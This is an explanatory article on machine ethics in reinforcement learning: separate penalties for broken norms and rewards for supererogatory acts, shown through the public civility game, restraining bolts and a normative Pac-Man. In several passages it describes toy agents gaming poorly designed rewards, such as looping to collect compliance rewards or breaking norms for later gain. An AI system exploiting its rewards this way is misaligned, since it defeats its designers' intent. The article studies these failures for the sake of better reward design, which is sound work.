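# Normative and evaluative rewards in machine ethics: penalising broken norms and rewarding admirable actions

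## Required actions, admirable actions and how an agent learns from reward

Machine ethics is the study of how machines behave towards people and other machines, and of how to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways. For a long time, researchers mostly wrote moral rules in formal logic and built programs that reasoned from them. Many have since turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) describe this shift and object that researchers have largely neglected moral philosophy in making it.

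A designer who trains an agent with rewards has to express moral judgements as numbers. One method, in use since 2020, does this with two separate rewards. The normative reward is negative when the agent breaks a norm and zero otherwise. A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action under stated conditions. The evaluative reward is positive when the agent does something morally good that it didn't have to do, and zero otherwise. The two rewards reflect a distinction in moral philosophy between what people have to do and what others admire them for doing.

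### A fourth class of actions

Moral philosophers traditionally classed actions as obligatory (such as repaying a debt), forbidden (such as stealing) or neutral (such as taking one of two equally good roads to work). *Supererogation and rules* (Feinberg, 1961) sets out much the same division, with actions that are permissible but not required in the middle. On the simplest reading, obligatory actions are good, forbidden actions are bad, and the rest are neither.

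The British philosopher J. O. Urmson attacked this scheme in his essay "Saints and Heroes" (1958). One of his cases is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. We admire this soldier, as Ryding (1985) observes in *Moraliskt överkvalificerade handlingar*, but we would not have reproached him for taking cover. The old scheme has no category that fits what he did. If the act were obligatory, taking cover would be wrong, and hardly anyone thinks so. If it were neutral, admiring it would be a mistake. It is plainly not forbidden. Urmson concluded that some actions are good to do but not wrong to leave undone. His soldier is invented, but Annas (2015), in *Virtue and Heroism*, discusses him alongside real people, including the inhabitants of the small French town of Le Chambon, who sheltered fugitive Jews during the wartime Occupation despite severe risks.

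Philosophers call such actions supererogatory, from a Latin verb for paying out more than one owes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word first appears in the Latin New Testament, in the parable of the Good Samaritan. Roman Catholic thinkers developed the idea, Lutherans and Calvinists attacked it, and secular philosophers gave it little direct attention before Urmson.

Most supererogatory actions are less dramatic than falling on a grenade. The entry *Supererogation* in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2013) lists very generous charity and sometimes forgiveness and minor favours, along with institutional examples such as the "extra credit" that teachers give. Extra credit is a fair model for the evaluative reward because a pupil gains points for work beyond the assignment but loses none for doing only the assignment.

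In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm extended the scheme in the other direction. He argued that a system with room for what is good but not obligatory should also have room for "what is bad but not forbidden" (quoted in Mellema, *Offence and Virtue Ethics*, online 2020). He called such actions offences. Keeping a table in a crowded café for an hour after finishing one's coffee might be an example. *Professor Urmson on ‘Saints and Heroes’* (online 2009) defends the three classes against Urmson, and philosophers who accept the fourth class still disagree about which actions belong in it.

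| Kind of action | Is it required or forbidden? | How praiseworthy is it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Required | Good, but no more than others expect | Repaying a debt |
| Forbidden | Forbidden | Bad | Stealing |
| Neutral | Neither | Neither good nor bad | Taking one of two equally good roads |
| Supererogatory | Neither | Good | Falling on the grenade |
| Offence | Neither | Bad | Keeping the café table |

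The last three rows, neutral actions, supererogatory actions and offences, are all permitted, so a list of norms is not enough to distinguish them. To tell them apart, we also have to ask how praiseworthy each action is.

The two questions also call for different sorts of answer. Knoks and Slavkovik explain that right and wrong do not come in degrees and have no neutral state between them. Good and bad do come in degrees, with a neutral point in the middle. Giving a whole weekend to a neighbour in trouble is better than giving an hour. A small theft may be less bad than a large one, but it is no less forbidden. A designer who works with norms alone therefore cannot express a preference between two permitted actions, while one who works only with a scale of goodness cannot mark the point at which poor conduct becomes forbidden.

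### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning proceeds in steps. At each step, the agent is in some state, a description of its situation, and takes one of the actions available in that state. The environment then moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives a number called a reward. A negative reward is a penalty. Researchers call this a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action.

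A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. Training is a search for the policy that collects the most reward, but "the most" needs a definition, because some rewards come early and others late. The usual one, which *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives in compact form, shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

value = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + γ³·r₄ + …

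Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. Suppose an agent walks to a goal three steps away. It receives −1 for each of the first two steps and 10 for the third, on which it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.7, the value of this walk is

−1 + 0.7 × (−1) + 0.49 × 10 = 3.2.

Now let the agent make a detour that adds one step. It receives −1 three times before the 10, and the value falls to

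−1 + 0.7 × (−1) + 0.49 × (−1) + 0.343 × 10 = 1.24.

The detour lowers the discounted total by 1.96. The additional −1 accounts for 0.49 of this, and the delay accounts for the other 1.47, since the 10 now counts for 3.43 instead of 4.9. A good deed that takes time therefore reduces the agent's total by more than the penalties for its extra steps. Where chance plays a part, the value of a policy is the expected discounted total, which is the average of this sum over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

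Even the better of the two walks includes two penalties. A negative reward does not necessarily keep an agent from an action, because the agent compares total rewards, and the best policy can include a step that is bad on its own. The designer wants this for the −1 that a walker receives per step, but it is a danger when the penalty stands for a broken norm, since the agent may break the norm for the sake of later rewards.

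Q-learning is a common way to find a good policy. The agent keeps a table of estimates, one for each pair of state and action, of the discounted total reward that will follow if it takes that action in that state and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state and action just used towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate for the new state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random in case the estimates are wrong. Under suitable conditions and with enough practice, the estimates settle, and the agent's policy is to take the action with the highest estimate in each state.

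### The public civility game

The early work on normative and evaluative rewards uses one small example, the public civility game. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) introduced it. Every day, two walkers head to their destinations, and one of them finds rubbish blocking the path. Putting it in the bin takes extra time.

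The street is a small grid of cells. With a clear path, each walker reaches its destination in three steps. At each time step, a walker either moves one cell (forward, left or right) or, if the rubbish is directly in front of it, pushes the rubbish in one of those directions. Two walkers cannot occupy the same cell. A state consists of the positions of the left walker, the right walker and the rubbish. The round ends when both walkers have arrived or time has run out.

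In the 2020 version, both walkers learn, and the rubbish starts in a random cell of the path, but never where a walker starts. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar simplified their game in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021). Only the left walker learns, the rubbish starts in its way, and the right walker follows a fixed pattern. This makes the moral choice easier to study, because the learner no longer has to adapt to another learner.

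The walker with rubbish in front of it can do one of three things:

- **Throw it at the other walker.** This clears the path quickly and hurts someone. A norm forbids it whenever the other walker is close by.
- **Throw it aside.** The walker waits until nobody is near and then pushes the rubbish out of its way. It breaks no norm, but it leaves the rubbish in the street.
- **Put it in the bin.** The walker pushes the rubbish all the way there before going on. No norm demands this, and the designers count it as praiseworthy.

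The game therefore has a forbidden action, a neutral one and a supererogatory one, but no obligatory one. (Someone who thinks walkers have a duty to bin rubbish they find would classify the actions differently.) The walker's goal is to arrive as fast as it can, which favours the forbidden action. If the designer adds only the norm, with a penalty large enough to deter, the walker stops throwing rubbish at people. But it gains nothing by going to the bin, because throwing the rubbish aside is also permissible and takes less time. To get clean streets as well as safe ones, the designer needs either a second norm that makes the admirable action a duty or a reward for praiseworthy conduct.

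### Why two moral rewards

The civility game grew out of research on social dilemmas, situations in which everyone ends up worse off if each participant pursues only its own benefit. Researchers had built computer models of these dilemmas to get agents to cooperate. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues thought these models lacked a moral side, because actions can matter as much as outcomes and people act on their society's values even when another course would serve them better. They therefore represented a moral value, such as civility, as a set of norms that support it and a function that scores how praiseworthy or blameworthy an action is under given conditions.

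The researchers tied the two components to the philosophers' distinction between required and admirable actions. Norms set the minimum that everyone may expect of everyone else, so complying with them earns no praise. Recommendations concern actions that are good to do but not bad to leave undone. The researchers called the pair the "signature" of a moral value to make clear that they did not claim to capture everything a moral value involves. They restated the division in 2021, and again in 2022 with Serramia.

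The 2021 version places it within multi-objective reinforcement learning. This differs from the ordinary kind only in having several reward functions, each with its own value function, as *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) explains. After every step the agent receives a list of numbers in place of a single number. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the approach as a popular way of giving a learning problem a moral dimension. In the work on normative and evaluative rewards the list has three entries:

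- the individual reward, R_0, for the task the agent was built for, with no moral content;
- the normative reward, R_N, which is zero or negative;
- the evaluative reward, R_E, which is zero or positive.

Each reward has its own expected discounted total, so a policy has three values: V_0, V_N and V_E.

With three values, it is not always clear which of two policies is better. A policy is clearly better if it dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. But a walker that throws the rubbish at someone has a higher V_0 than one that uses the bin, and a lower V_N and V_E, so neither dominates. The designer has to decide how to weigh the three values against one another. A common way is to combine them into a single number, after which ordinary methods such as Q-learning apply.

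Knoks and Slavkovik give a reason for keeping the task reward, R_0, separate from the moral rewards instead of writing a single reward from the beginning. They discuss an earlier experiment in which Noothigattu and colleagues trained an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The rewards behind the supposedly ethical policy came from demonstrations of the desired play, and they mixed ordinary game rewards with the intended moral penalties. Knoks and Slavkovik object that such a mixture provides no principled basis for calling any action or policy moral, because no part of the reward represents morality alone.

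Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use two moral rewards because an agent with only one might learn to pile up praiseworthy actions while disregarding some of its requirements. For example, suppose a walker meets rubbish many times a day. If one moral score records everything, a day with nine pieces put in the bin and one thrown at a passer-by may score higher than a day on which the walker threw every piece harmlessly aside. With two scores, the attack still shows in V_N, which is zero only if the policy never breaks a norm. No amount of binning can bring a negative V_N back to zero.

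The agent therefore meets its requirements exactly when V_N is zero. How far V_N falls below zero depends on how often and how soon the agent breaks norms, and on the penalties the designer chose. But the agent learns whichever policy does best under the designer's method of combining the scores, rather than using each score separately. If the designer simply adds them, nine rewards for binning can still outweigh one penalty for hitting a passer-by.

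## Deciding which actions are required and which are only admirable

Before writing either moral reward, a designer has to decide which of the agent's actions are subject to norms and which merely deserve praise or blame. In 2022 Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors precisely defined a moral value as a finite set of norms paired with an evaluation function, E, which assigns an action a number between −1 and 1. An action that strongly promotes the value scores 1, and one that strongly works against it scores −1.

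A consistency rule links the norms to the scores by requiring prohibited actions to score below zero and obligatory actions to score at least zero. The rule doesn't limit the scores of other actions, so supererogatory ones can score high. The definition also assumes that the norms never contradict one another, which excludes genuine moral dilemmas.

For the public civility game, one norm and three scores are enough:

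| Action | Norm | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other walker | Prohibited | −1 | Forbidden |
| Throw it aside when nobody is near | None | 0 | Neutral |
| Put it in the bin | None | 1 | Supererogatory |

The 2022 example gives scores only for hitting someone and for using the bin. In the 2020 version, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gave every other action a neutral score of zero.

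The 2020 version defined a norm by a condition, the action it regulates and the size of the punishment. For example, the norm against throwing rubbish at people applied when another walker was adjacent and the rubbish was directly in front of the agent. The evaluation function also took a condition. The 2022 version removed the condition from both and made the circumstances part of what each action's name means, so "hit" means throwing rubbish at a nearby walker after coming across the rubbish. This works in a game with three choices, but in a larger problem the designer would need a new action name every time circumstances changed an action's moral status.

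### Praiseworthy duties and blameworthy permissions

The same action can be required of one agent and admirable in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares firefighters who run into a burning house with a bystander who takes a similar risk. People praise the firefighters even though running in is their job. Unlike the bystander, they can truthfully say that they only did their duty.

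The consistency rule allows the firefighters' rescue any score from 0 to 1. The encyclopedia's distinction between merit and praise can help a designer choose one. Merit belongs to the action and comes from going beyond duty. Praise concerns how a person faced a challenge, so someone who overcame fear to do their duty can also receive it. E scores actions, not the people who perform them, so a designer who accepts this distinction would give the firefighters' rescue 0 and the bystander's a positive score.

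A designer might still want to give a demanding duty a positive score as an extra incentive, but a positive score would then no longer distinguish admirable actions from obligatory ones. If the evaluative reward is meant to record only what goes beyond duty, zero seems the better score for obligatory actions.

Permitted actions can also deserve blame. Someone might think that throwing rubbish aside is inconsiderate even when it hits nobody, and score it at −0.2 without wanting a norm against it. The 2020 consistency rule required any action that a norm explicitly permits to score at least zero. The 2022 rule dropped that requirement, so it allows for the permitted but blameworthy actions that Chisholm called offences.

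They may not need much room. The encyclopedia notes that convincing offences are hard to find outside trivial cases much like the café table. An extremely bad action that morality permits is much harder to imagine than an extremely good one that it doesn't require, because prohibitions exist to rule out extremely bad actions. If a designer's list includes a permitted action with a score near −1, the designer has probably left out a norm.

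Some duties require an agent to help sometimes but not always. Philosophers call these imperfect duties, and giving to charity is the usual example. They are as binding as other duties but leave the agent some choice about when and how to fulfil them. A norm that obliges the agent to help at every opportunity is too strict, but without any norm, an agent that never helps has done nothing wrong.

One solution is to keep a count. Suppose a walker finds one piece of rubbish a day and has a duty to bin at least two a week. The designer adds to the state the number of days left in the week and the number of pieces the walker still has to bin. Binning becomes obligatory only when the walker needs every remaining day to reach two. Binning is therefore optional on Monday, but if the walker throws the rubbish aside from Monday to Friday, it must use the bin on Saturday and Sunday.

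Even with a weekly quota, the designer has to decide whether Monday's trip to the bin is admirable or just counts towards the two trips the walker is required to make. If it just counts towards the quota, only the third trip in a week earns a positive score. Kant sometimes described imperfect duties as duties to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others. A quota doesn't capture that, because a walker could bin exactly two pieces of litter every week without caring about clean streets.

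### The All or Nothing Problem

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton published a case in which whether an action is wrong depends on what else the agent could have done. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, calls it "Armsgiving". Two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, or you can sacrifice your arms to save either one child or both. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so large. It also seems wrong to save only one, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice.

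If saving both were impossible, saving one would be heroic:

| Available options | Save neither | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither or one | Permitted | Supererogatory | Not available |
| Neither, one or both | Permitted | Wrong | Supererogatory |

No fixed label for "save one" is correct in both rows. The designer needs a norm with a condition, such as "do not save only one when you could save both at no greater cost". The 2020 form of a norm can include this condition, but with the 2022 form the designer would have to treat "save one when both are possible" as a separate action. Either way, someone has to compare the costs of the available actions before knowing whether a norm applies.

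Horton's main concern was a puzzle about the second row. Suppose you dislike one of the children and are willing to save only the other. If saving neither is permissible and saving one is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither rather than save one. Yet a moral view that discourages you from saving a child can hardly be right. This conclusion depends on a principle that Horton found intuitive, that if one action is permissible and another is wrong, we ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one.

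Horton avoided the conclusion by denying that saving neither is always permissible. If you are willing to give up your arms to save one child, you can't use their loss to justify not saving both. So you ought to save both, and if you don't, you ought to save one. Pummer points out that, on this account, nobody ever performs a supererogatory act of beneficence, because anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it and was therefore required to. The account also requires more of a willing person who holds back than of a miser who was never willing.

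Pummer instead rejects the principle, using a more extreme example. You can do nothing, or press a button that saves a hundred children and drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. A second button has the same effects and also saves another child from losing a foot. Doing nothing is permissible, but pressing the first button is wrong because you needlessly let a child lose a foot. By Horton's principle, if you aren't going to press the second button, you ought to let all hundred children die. Pummer finds this absurd, and it is hard to disagree. He proposes that some wrong actions are conditionally permissible, so that if you aren't going to do the best thing, you may do the next best.

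Another answer is to deny that saving one child is wrong. *Something Is Okay!* holds that people may go some way towards benefiting others without going all the way. The disagreement also matters for charitable giving. Sinclair explains in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?* (2018) that Horton and Pummer have used rescue cases to argue that donors have a conditional duty. If they give to charity at all, they must give to the most cost-effective one, other things being equal.

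For a learning agent, the conclusion that Horton wanted to avoid can become actual behaviour. Suppose an agent adds up all its rewards. Sacrificing its arms costs it 3, and the designer gives it 5 for saving one child and 10 for saving both. Because of a flaw in its task reward, saving the second child costs it a further 8, which plays the part of the dislike in Horton's story. The totals are:

- save neither: 0
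- save one: −3 + 5 = 2
- save both: −3 + 10 − 8 = −1

The agent saves one child. The designer then adds a norm against saving only one, with a penalty of 1. The consistency rule requires a prohibited action to score below zero, so the agent also loses the reward of 5. Saving one child now yields −3 − 1 = −4, and the agent saves neither. Although the norm was reasonable, adding it causes the death of a child the agent would have saved. The designer could correct the task reward or give more for saving both, but would first have to notice the flaw.

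The consistency rule causes trouble even before anyone writes a reward. Pummer thinks that saving a hundred children with the wrong button is morally better than doing nothing, even though the first is wrong and the second is not. If a designer treats doing nothing as neutral and scores it 0, the rule requires a negative score for the rescue because it is wrong. Letting a hundred children die then ranks above saving them. To correct the order, the designer would have to score doing nothing even lower, and so blame someone for not choosing an excruciating death. The rule comes close to building in the assumption that a wrong action is worse than a permissible one. Philosophers commonly make this assumption, but Pummer cites two, Daniel Muñoz and Douglas Portmore, who challenge it.

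### Is the best action always required?

Some philosophers think that no action is admirable but optional. Their main argument is that if an action is good, there are reasons to do it, and if it is the best action available, those reasons outweigh all the reasons against it. Someone who fails to do what the strongest reasons support has no defence against blame, so the best action is always obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the principle behind this argument the "good-ought tie-up". Fritts and Miller, in *Must we be perfect?* (2021), appeal both to this principle and to a general preference for simpler theories.

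If they are right, the designer's table for civility is wrong. Using the bin is the best thing the walker can do, so a norm should require it, and throwing the rubbish aside should break that norm.

The usual reply is that "ought" has more than one meaning. The encyclopedia's examples are "you ought to see the current Caravaggio exhibition", which is a recommendation, and "you ought to attend the next faculty meeting", which is closer to an order. It may be true that people ought to do the best they can in the first sense, even if they don't have to. This blocks the argument, but it doesn't explain why some excellent actions should only be recommended when they could be required.

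One explanation for why some good actions are not required is that morality would otherwise demand too much. In 1972 Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Followed strictly, this principle would require most people in rich countries to give away much of what they spend on themselves. Susan Hale similarly concluded in 1991 that someone who is asked to give their holiday money to relieve suffering in Africa has a duty to give it. Critics answer that such a theory is too demanding and reduces generosity to mere compliance with duty. Philosophers call this the demandingness objection, and they often trace it to Bernard Williams's 1973 critique of utilitarianism.

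The objection is convincing to anyone who already believes that large sacrifices are optional, but Singer doesn't believe this, so it gives him little reason to change his mind. The critics need to explain why people may refuse to make such sacrifices. Thomas Nagel argued that people have reasons of their own, arising from their projects and desires, which sometimes outweigh the reason to do the most good. Shelly Kagan objected that if these personal reasons outweigh it, making the sacrifice would be irrational, and yet we think people are free to make it. A satisfactory account has to allow people to refuse the sacrifice without implying that it would be irrational to make it.

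Horgan and Timmons (2010) call this difficulty the "paradox" of supererogation, because it is puzzling how an action can be morally better than the alternatives and still be optional. The encyclopedia links their work to the idea that some reasons confer merit on an action without requiring it. Such a reason counts in favour of the soldier falling on the grenade, but if he takes cover instead, he has ignored no demand and needs no excuse.

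The philosopher Katie Steele describes the popular response more generally, as positing two moral points of view, one that separates permissible from impermissible acts and another that ranks the permissible ones. The norms and the evaluation function match these almost exactly. Steele argues that this response only pushes the paradox one step back. Her worry also applies in practice, because a designer who has written two sets of moral judgements still has to tell the agent what to do, all things considered.

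A definition of ethical behaviour can easily blur the distinction between required and admirable actions. In 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors defined behaviour as ethical only if it complies with every norm and is also as praiseworthy as possible. In the civility game, only using the bin qualifies. A walker that waits and throws the rubbish aside has done nothing forbidden, but its behaviour is still not "ethical". They concede that the definition may seem too restrictive, but say their mathematical guarantees require it. That is a fair defence of a technical term, but a designer who follows the definition will train the agent to treat the admirable action much as if it were required.

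### The least one can do

Logicians have tried to make the distinction precise without numbers. Standard systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can express that an action is required, forbidden or optional, but not that it goes beyond duty. *Making room for going beyond the call* (McNamara, 1996) aims to add this concept. A companion paper (McNamara, 1996) collects the everyday concepts that such a logic has to capture and sketches a formal framework for them.

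The framework starts from complete alternatives, each a whole way things could go, rather than from single actions. Some alternatives are morally acceptable, and these are ranked from lowest to highest, with ties allowed. The framework defines its other concepts by where in this ranking a statement is true.

Suppose the walker can deal with the rubbish in the same three ways as before, with or without whistling. Every alternative in which it hits someone is unacceptable. Of the acceptable alternatives, throwing the rubbish aside ranks lowest and using the bin ranks highest. Whistling does not affect the ranking.

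| Notion | Where the statement is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Must | In every acceptable alternative | The walker hits nobody |
| The least one can do | In every lowest-ranked acceptable alternative | It throws the rubbish aside |
| Ought | In every highest-ranked acceptable alternative | It uses the bin |
| Beyond the call of duty | In some acceptable alternative, but in none of the lowest | It uses the bin |
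| Permissible but not the best | In some acceptable alternative, but in none of the highest | It throws the rubbish aside |
| Indifferent | In some alternatives and not in others, at every acceptable rank | It whistles |

Using the bin and whistling are both optional, since the walker does each in some acceptable alternatives and not in others, but only whistling is indifferent. The old threefold scheme treated "optional" and "indifferent" as one category, which is why it had no category for what Urmson's soldier did. The table also separates "must" from "ought", since the walker ought to use the bin but doesn't have to. McNamara defends this separation at length in *Must I Do What I Ought?* and argues that twentieth-century ethics and deontic logic rested on a false presupposition about it.

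The framework handles part of Horton's case well. Saving neither child and saving both are acceptable, with saving both ranked higher. Saving exactly one happens in no acceptable alternative, so it is forbidden. The framework works out the acceptable alternatives afresh for each set of options, so an action doesn't have to keep the same label in every situation. But it ranks only acceptable alternatives, so it cannot express Pummer's judgement that saving one child, though wrong, is better than saving none.

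*Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* concludes that supererogation makes sense only if an act's rightness depends on more than one dimension and on how the act compares with its alternatives. This conclusion fits both halves of the result above.

A designer can use McNamara's line between acceptable and unacceptable alternatives to write norms, but his ranking is less useful for writing scores. It places using the bin above throwing the rubbish aside but doesn't fix by how much, and a learning agent needs a number. The framework also cannot express praise or blame for the agent, as McNamara later pointed out. It only ranks what happens. This limitation may not matter much for an agent walking on a small grid.

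Selmer Bringsjord has proposed an "ethical hierarchy" for machine ethics that includes both robots and humans. He started by asking whether robots can be more moral than humans. If morality consisted only of obligations, no human or robot could be more moral than a robot that broke none of them. Bringsjord considers the current emphasis on robots' legal obligations sensible for now but inadequate. He also argues that the great majority of today's deontic logics are not expressive enough for robot or human ethics.

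## Writing the penalty for broken norms

A designer who has a list of norms can turn it into a normative reward by working out the loss from each norm and adding the losses up. In their 2020 version, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gave each norm n a penalty function, P_n. It returns the norm's own punishment, p, if the norm's condition holds in the current state and the agent either does the action the norm forbids or fails to do the one it obliges. Otherwise it returns zero. The normative reward for taking action a in state s is minus the sum over all k norms:

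R_N(s, a) = −[P₁(s, a) + P₂(s, a) + … + P_k(s, a)]

Suppose a walker has rubbish in front of it, a neighbour beside it and a cyclist coming up behind. One norm forbids throwing the rubbish at the neighbour, with a punishment of 10 for breaking it. Another obliges the walker to step right for the cyclist, with a punishment of 4.

| Action | Loss from the first norm | Loss from the second norm | R_N | R_N if every violation costs 1 |
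|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the neighbour | 10 | 4 | −14 | −2 |
| Step left | 0 | 4 | −4 | −1 |
| Step right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A norm that permits an action never adds a penalty, but it doesn't cancel one. If one norm forbids an action and another permits it in an emergency, the agent is still penalised for taking that action in an emergency, so the designer has to write the exception into the condition of the prohibition.

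The last column follows the 2022 version, which gives every violation a penalty of 1. Equal penalties are simpler to write, but they don't reflect how serious each violation is. Leaving discounting aside, a walker that blocks a cyclist twice loses 8 under the separate punishments, and one that hits a neighbour once loses 10. With equal penalties they lose 2 and 1, so hitting the neighbour counts as less serious. This does little harm while the agent can obey every norm, because full obedience scores zero whatever the punishments are, but it becomes a problem when chance or a conflict between norms makes some violation unavoidable and the agent has to find the least serious one.

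### Why not reward obedience?

Rewarding an agent for complying with a norm can be less effective than penalising it for violations, because an agent complies with a conditional norm whenever the condition is absent. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that vehicles must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. A car rewarded for satisfying this rule earns the reward on every empty street, so it may learn to prolong its journey.

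The restraining bolt is a technique that Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues published in 2019 and named after a device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. The designer writes each requirement as a logical formula and attaches a reward to it. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) applied the technique to conditional norms and saw agents get stuck in cycles, collecting rewards for compliance.

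They also worked out a case in which no size of reward is right. A merchant starts in a dangerous area, where bandits attack it. On the way to the market it passes a rock with ore and a tree. Extracting ore or wood earns 50 points, and unloading either at the market earns 100. A norm forbids taking wood, and the merchant receives r points for every step on which it doesn't violate the norm. It can follow one of three policies:

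- **Take only the ore:** 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)
- **Take the ore and the wood:** 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴
- **Stay with the bandits:** r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

A merchant that stays makes fifteen failed attempts to escape and then loses 50 points for its injuries. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, no value of r makes the merchant both leave the wood alone and prefer the market to the bandits, because the first happens only if r is above 50 + 100γ⁶, or 103.14, and the second only if r is below 59.99.

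If the merchant loses r points for taking wood, instead of receiving the reward, then taking only the ore is worth 75.37 and staying with the bandits is worth −10.29, whatever the value of r. The penalty still has to exceed 103.14 to protect the tree, but it no longer has an upper limit.

Neufeld and her co-authors therefore reversed the technique. Their normative restraining bolt penalises violations and gives no reward for compliance. They took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose violation necessarily brings a sanction. The R_N of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues already has this form, since it is zero when the agent obeys a norm or the norm doesn't apply.

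### Deadlines, exceptions and second-best duties

The 2020 penalty function depends only on the current state and action, which makes it awkward to use for a norm that covers a sequence of actions, such as "after leaving home, reach the market before sunset". With a normative restraining bolt, the designer writes a formula describing a violation of each norm, using a logic with operators for "eventually" and "until". A program converts the formula into an automaton, which changes state as the agent acts and enters a final state when the violation is complete. The agent then receives the penalty for that norm.

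The agent's state includes the state of every automaton, so it records how far each violation has progressed. Ordinary Q-learning therefore still works.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on a larger map, training the merchant for 5,000 rounds under each set of norms. A merchant facing a penalty of 50 for missing the sunset deadline took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

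An exception adds a reward that cancels the norm's penalty. In one test, a norm forbade taking wood, with a penalty of 100, but the merchant had permission to take some if it was carrying none. Whenever the exception applied, the merchant received a reward of 100. It took wood once and then took no more. The reward doesn't bring back the problem of rewarding obedience, because the merchant can get it only by doing something that incurs an equal penalty.

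Some duties, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only after the agent has broken another duty. In AIhub's driving example, a driver should keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind, but if the car behind is too close, the driver should slow down to leave more space in front. If a logic treats these two rules as a single requirement, the second has no effect, because the agent has already failed.

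Separate penalties solve this. The merchant receives a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and a further penalty of 120 if bandits attack and it does anything except unload its goods for them.

| What the merchant does | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| Stays out of the dangerous area | 0 |
| Enters and unloads when attacked | 5 |
| Enters and fights | 125 |

The map was designed so that the merchant had to cross one dangerous area. The merchant unloaded its goods there and then avoided a second dangerous area that it could have crossed to get more resources.

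The penalties in R_N have to outweigh the temptation to break each norm, so their sizes here don't show how serious the violations are. Avoiding danger is the primary duty, yet the penalty for violating it is only 5. The other penalty is presumably larger because the merchant loses so much by surrendering the goods.

### Does the size of the penalty matter?

Neufeld and her co-authors found these penalties by trial and error. Two years earlier, Neufeld had argued in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* that a designer needn't worry about the size of the penalties.

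In that work, a program called a normative supervisor issues the penalties. It translates the agent's situation and the norms into a logic that allows rules to have exceptions, then passes the result to a theorem prover. If the prover can derive that the agent's chosen action is forbidden, the agent receives a fixed penalty. The designer therefore doesn't have to list every forbidden action. In Neufeld's version of Pac-Man, the only duty is to be benevolent. Two further rules state that eating a person isn't benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. From these, the prover derives that Pac-Man must not eat the ghost.

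The game took place on a grid of five cells by three, with eleven food pellets and one ghost, which moved at random. Winning earned 500 points, losing cost 500, each step cost 1 and eating the ghost earned 200. Neufeld trained the agents for 9,000 games and tested them on another 1,000:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
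| Task reward and penalty | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |

The penalty prevented five out of six violations. With an added filter that removed forbidden actions before the agent chose, violations fell to 0.001. When Neufeld added a rule permitting Pac-Man to eat the ghost, the agent trained with penalties ate as many ghosts as the one trained without them.

Neufeld's claim about the size of the penalty has a short proof. If every violation carries the same penalty, doubling that penalty doubles the V_N of every policy. The policies stay in the same order, so the best one is still best. The same holds for any other change in the size of the penalty.

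This is true, but the result is narrower than the abstract's phrase "regardless of the magnitude of the punishment" suggests. The proof compares policies by V_N alone. Once a designer adds the penalty to the task reward, its size matters again, because a penalty of 1 can't outweigh a bonus of 200. Neufeld dealt with this in one agent by multiplying the penalty by a weight large enough to secure compliance, and in another by ranking compliance above the task, which required no weight. With the first agent, the designer still has to choose a large enough number, but for the weight instead of the penalty, since a penalty of 1 with a weight of 300 has the same effect as a penalty of 300 with a weight of 1.

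The proof also requires the same penalty for every violation. If the penalty is 10 for hitting someone and 4 for blocking a cyclist, doubling only the second changes which violations the agent should avoid first. The best V_N may not be zero, so the result doesn't guarantee that the agent never breaks a norm. Neufeld fixed the penalty at 1 throughout the experiments, so they don't test the claim.

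Later experiments varied the size of the penalty and added it directly to the agent's task reward. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained agents with neural networks on a larger Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and tried penalties between 50 and 5,000. As the penalty for eating a ghost rose, violations and scores fell, then levelled off. The best penalty by the researchers' measure was 1,637, about eight times the bonus for eating a ghost. In deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, the penalty cut violations from 3.71 per game to 0.009 and the average score from 1,490 to 869.

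### When the agent can't obey every norm

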